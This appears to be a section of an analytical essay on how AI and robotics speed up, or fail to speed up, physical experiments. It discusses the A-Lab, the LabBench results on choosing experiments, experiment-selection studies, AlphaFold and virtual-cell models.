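The most direct way to speed up physical trials is to let robots run them. The A-Lab, operated by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes new inorganic materials, including some for batteries. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how its robots mix powders in small crucibles, grind them with beads, and bake them in ovens. An X-ray scan shows what has formed, and for battery materials another test measures how well ions move through the material. A custom AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round of recipes.

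Sisson reports that the A-Lab completes these cycles roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Running 168 hours a week instead of 40 would account for a factor of only about four. The rest presumably comes from handling many samples at once and from shorter gaps between steps, since automation doesn't make a powder bake faster. The gain is therefore largest where people's time was what slowed the work.

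The lab runs unattended for less time than that suggests. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty powder container stops the whole line, and the robots can't always reset themselves. A graduate student then gets an alert, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button. People also set the direction of the research.

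The more serious failure was in judging the results. In 2023 the team reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. This is a laboratory example of the weak-selector problem, because a faster laboratory also produces more results wrongly counted as successes in the same time, and people have to find them.

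Few kinds of science can yet be automated the way the A-Lab is. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can mostly do only some chemistry experiments and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. The equipment can also be prohibitively expensive. Robots are making some physical trials much faster, but mainly those in which the material reacts quickly. They help much less when a mouse takes months to develop a disease, and they don't make patients in trials of AI-designed drugs get better any sooner.

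### Choosing the next experiment

A laboratory can also save time by running fewer poorly chosen experiments. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can help even where physical experiments remain the slowest step, because it can compare past results with competing hypotheses on a scale no individual could match, and so improve the design of the next experiment.

There is some evidence that physical trials are speeding up. Owkin's *Towards AI scientists that learn from the lab* reports that agents looking for the genes behind a change in cells found nearly three times as many (166–185% more) as random selection did with the same number of tests, when the agents received results after each round. Owkin sells AI for drug research, though, and a biologist would also do better than random selection.

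*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a harder test from the company Gamow Labs, uses 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent sees the records that existed at the time and must commit to a next step. Graders then check its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

GPT-6 Astra passed 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 40.5%, though Astra took a median of five minutes per task and Opus took 35. The other three agents scored between 18% and 30%. The pass rates, averaged over all five, depend on what each criterion asked for:

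| What the criterion asked for | Pass rate | Criteria no agent passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify what something is | 47% | 32% |
| Reconstruct or explain an analysis | 38% | 37% |
| Combine several pieces of evidence | 31% | 38% |
| Choose, commit or rank | 21% | 64% |

No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. Running several different models would not have helped much, since all five failed the same 182 of the 406 criteria.

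In one task a compound had triggered an unusually strong early signal in dying cells, and nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. If each experiment takes a month, that mistake delays the right test by a month. A laboratory with room for two experiments at once could run both and avoid the delay, so parallel trials can make up for poor judgment about which to run first. This requires spare capacity, which most of the scientists in the Google survey who have a growing backlog presumably lack.

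Reilly and colleagues then chose five key decisions that every agent had got wrong and gave Astra one extra sentence about each. For the dying cells, they told Astra to prioritize the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander. Astra got all five decisions right, and its score on the dying-cell task rose from 20% to 75%. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. But people who knew the answer wrote the sentences, and knowing which consideration matters is most of the judgment. The result fits Greenblatt's experience that a little human advice helps a lot.

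Gamow Labs offers to produce such tasks at scale, so it benefits commercially if models appear to need them. It also reworked any task that a model passed too easily, which lowers the scores. The standard is one laboratory's decisions, which may not have been the best ones. The gap between identifying and choosing is more convincing than the overall 41%, because these biases should affect both kinds of criterion.

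Opus 5.5 did better than human experts on TasteVal, where it saw a score after each experiment and could correct itself. In LabBench it had to choose with no feedback, as a biologist does when the next result is weeks away. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) separates choosing experiments from learning from their results, using a simulated system with three variables where an AI has to work out the law behind the data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had trouble deciding to measure in the range that mattered, but it found the true law all ten times it measured at three or more points across that range.

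The study traces this to scientists' sensible habits of preferring simple theories and running experiments where rival theories make different predictions. But if all the current theories make the same wrong predictions in some region, nobody has a reason to measure there. The study suggests spreading the early experiments across wide gaps in the data and then concentrating on any odd results. That takes extra trials, which are easy to run in a simulation but expensive in a laboratory.

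AI could perhaps at least rank ideas for testing, but a model trained on scientists' ratings would favour safe experiments. In Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that AI had generated from their own papers. Automated judges, including the strongest models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better and was about as consistent with the scientists as human peer reviewers are. But the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new.

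### Predicting the result instead

The remaining option is to skip the test, which has largely worked for finding the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the amino acid sequence, often accurately enough that researchers start from the prediction instead of running the experiment they would once have needed.

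AlphaFold could do this because biologists had spent decades determining structures by experiment and depositing them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), which gave the model examples to learn from. Biologists could also check predictions fairly by withholding newly measured structures until the predictions were in. It also helped that many proteins have essentially one structure to find. Even with a predicted shape, Hall notes, biologists still have to make a protein and test it in a living system to find out what it does.

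Whole cells have been much harder to predict. Several groups are building "virtual cells", models that predict how a cell's gene activity will change in response to a drug or a genetic edit. Xaira Therapeutics has one with 4.9 billion parameters, according to GEN's *Virtual Cells Go Multiscale to Predict Complex Biology*, which also quotes a developer saying that the field has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank for cells. R&D World reports that current models often struggle to get past correlations and predict how a cell will respond to a specific drug or genetic change. In October 2026 the Zitnik Lab announced that, in its tests, AI models that reason about biology often didn't use the biological data they received. A model that ignores the data on a particular cell may be repeating what is generally true of such genes, and that can't replace a test on that cell.

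The mouse-brain atlas is the kind of data these models need, but it covers 1,947 genes disrupted only one at a time. Many diseases involve several genes, and those 1,947 genes form nearly 1.9 million pairs. At 4,000 cells per pair, measuring them all would take about 7.5 billion cells, or the brains of some 72,000 mice at the atlas's number of cells per mouse. A model that could predict the effects of disrupting pairs from the single disruptions would save almost all of that work, but biologists would have to measure a good sample of the pairs before they could trust it.
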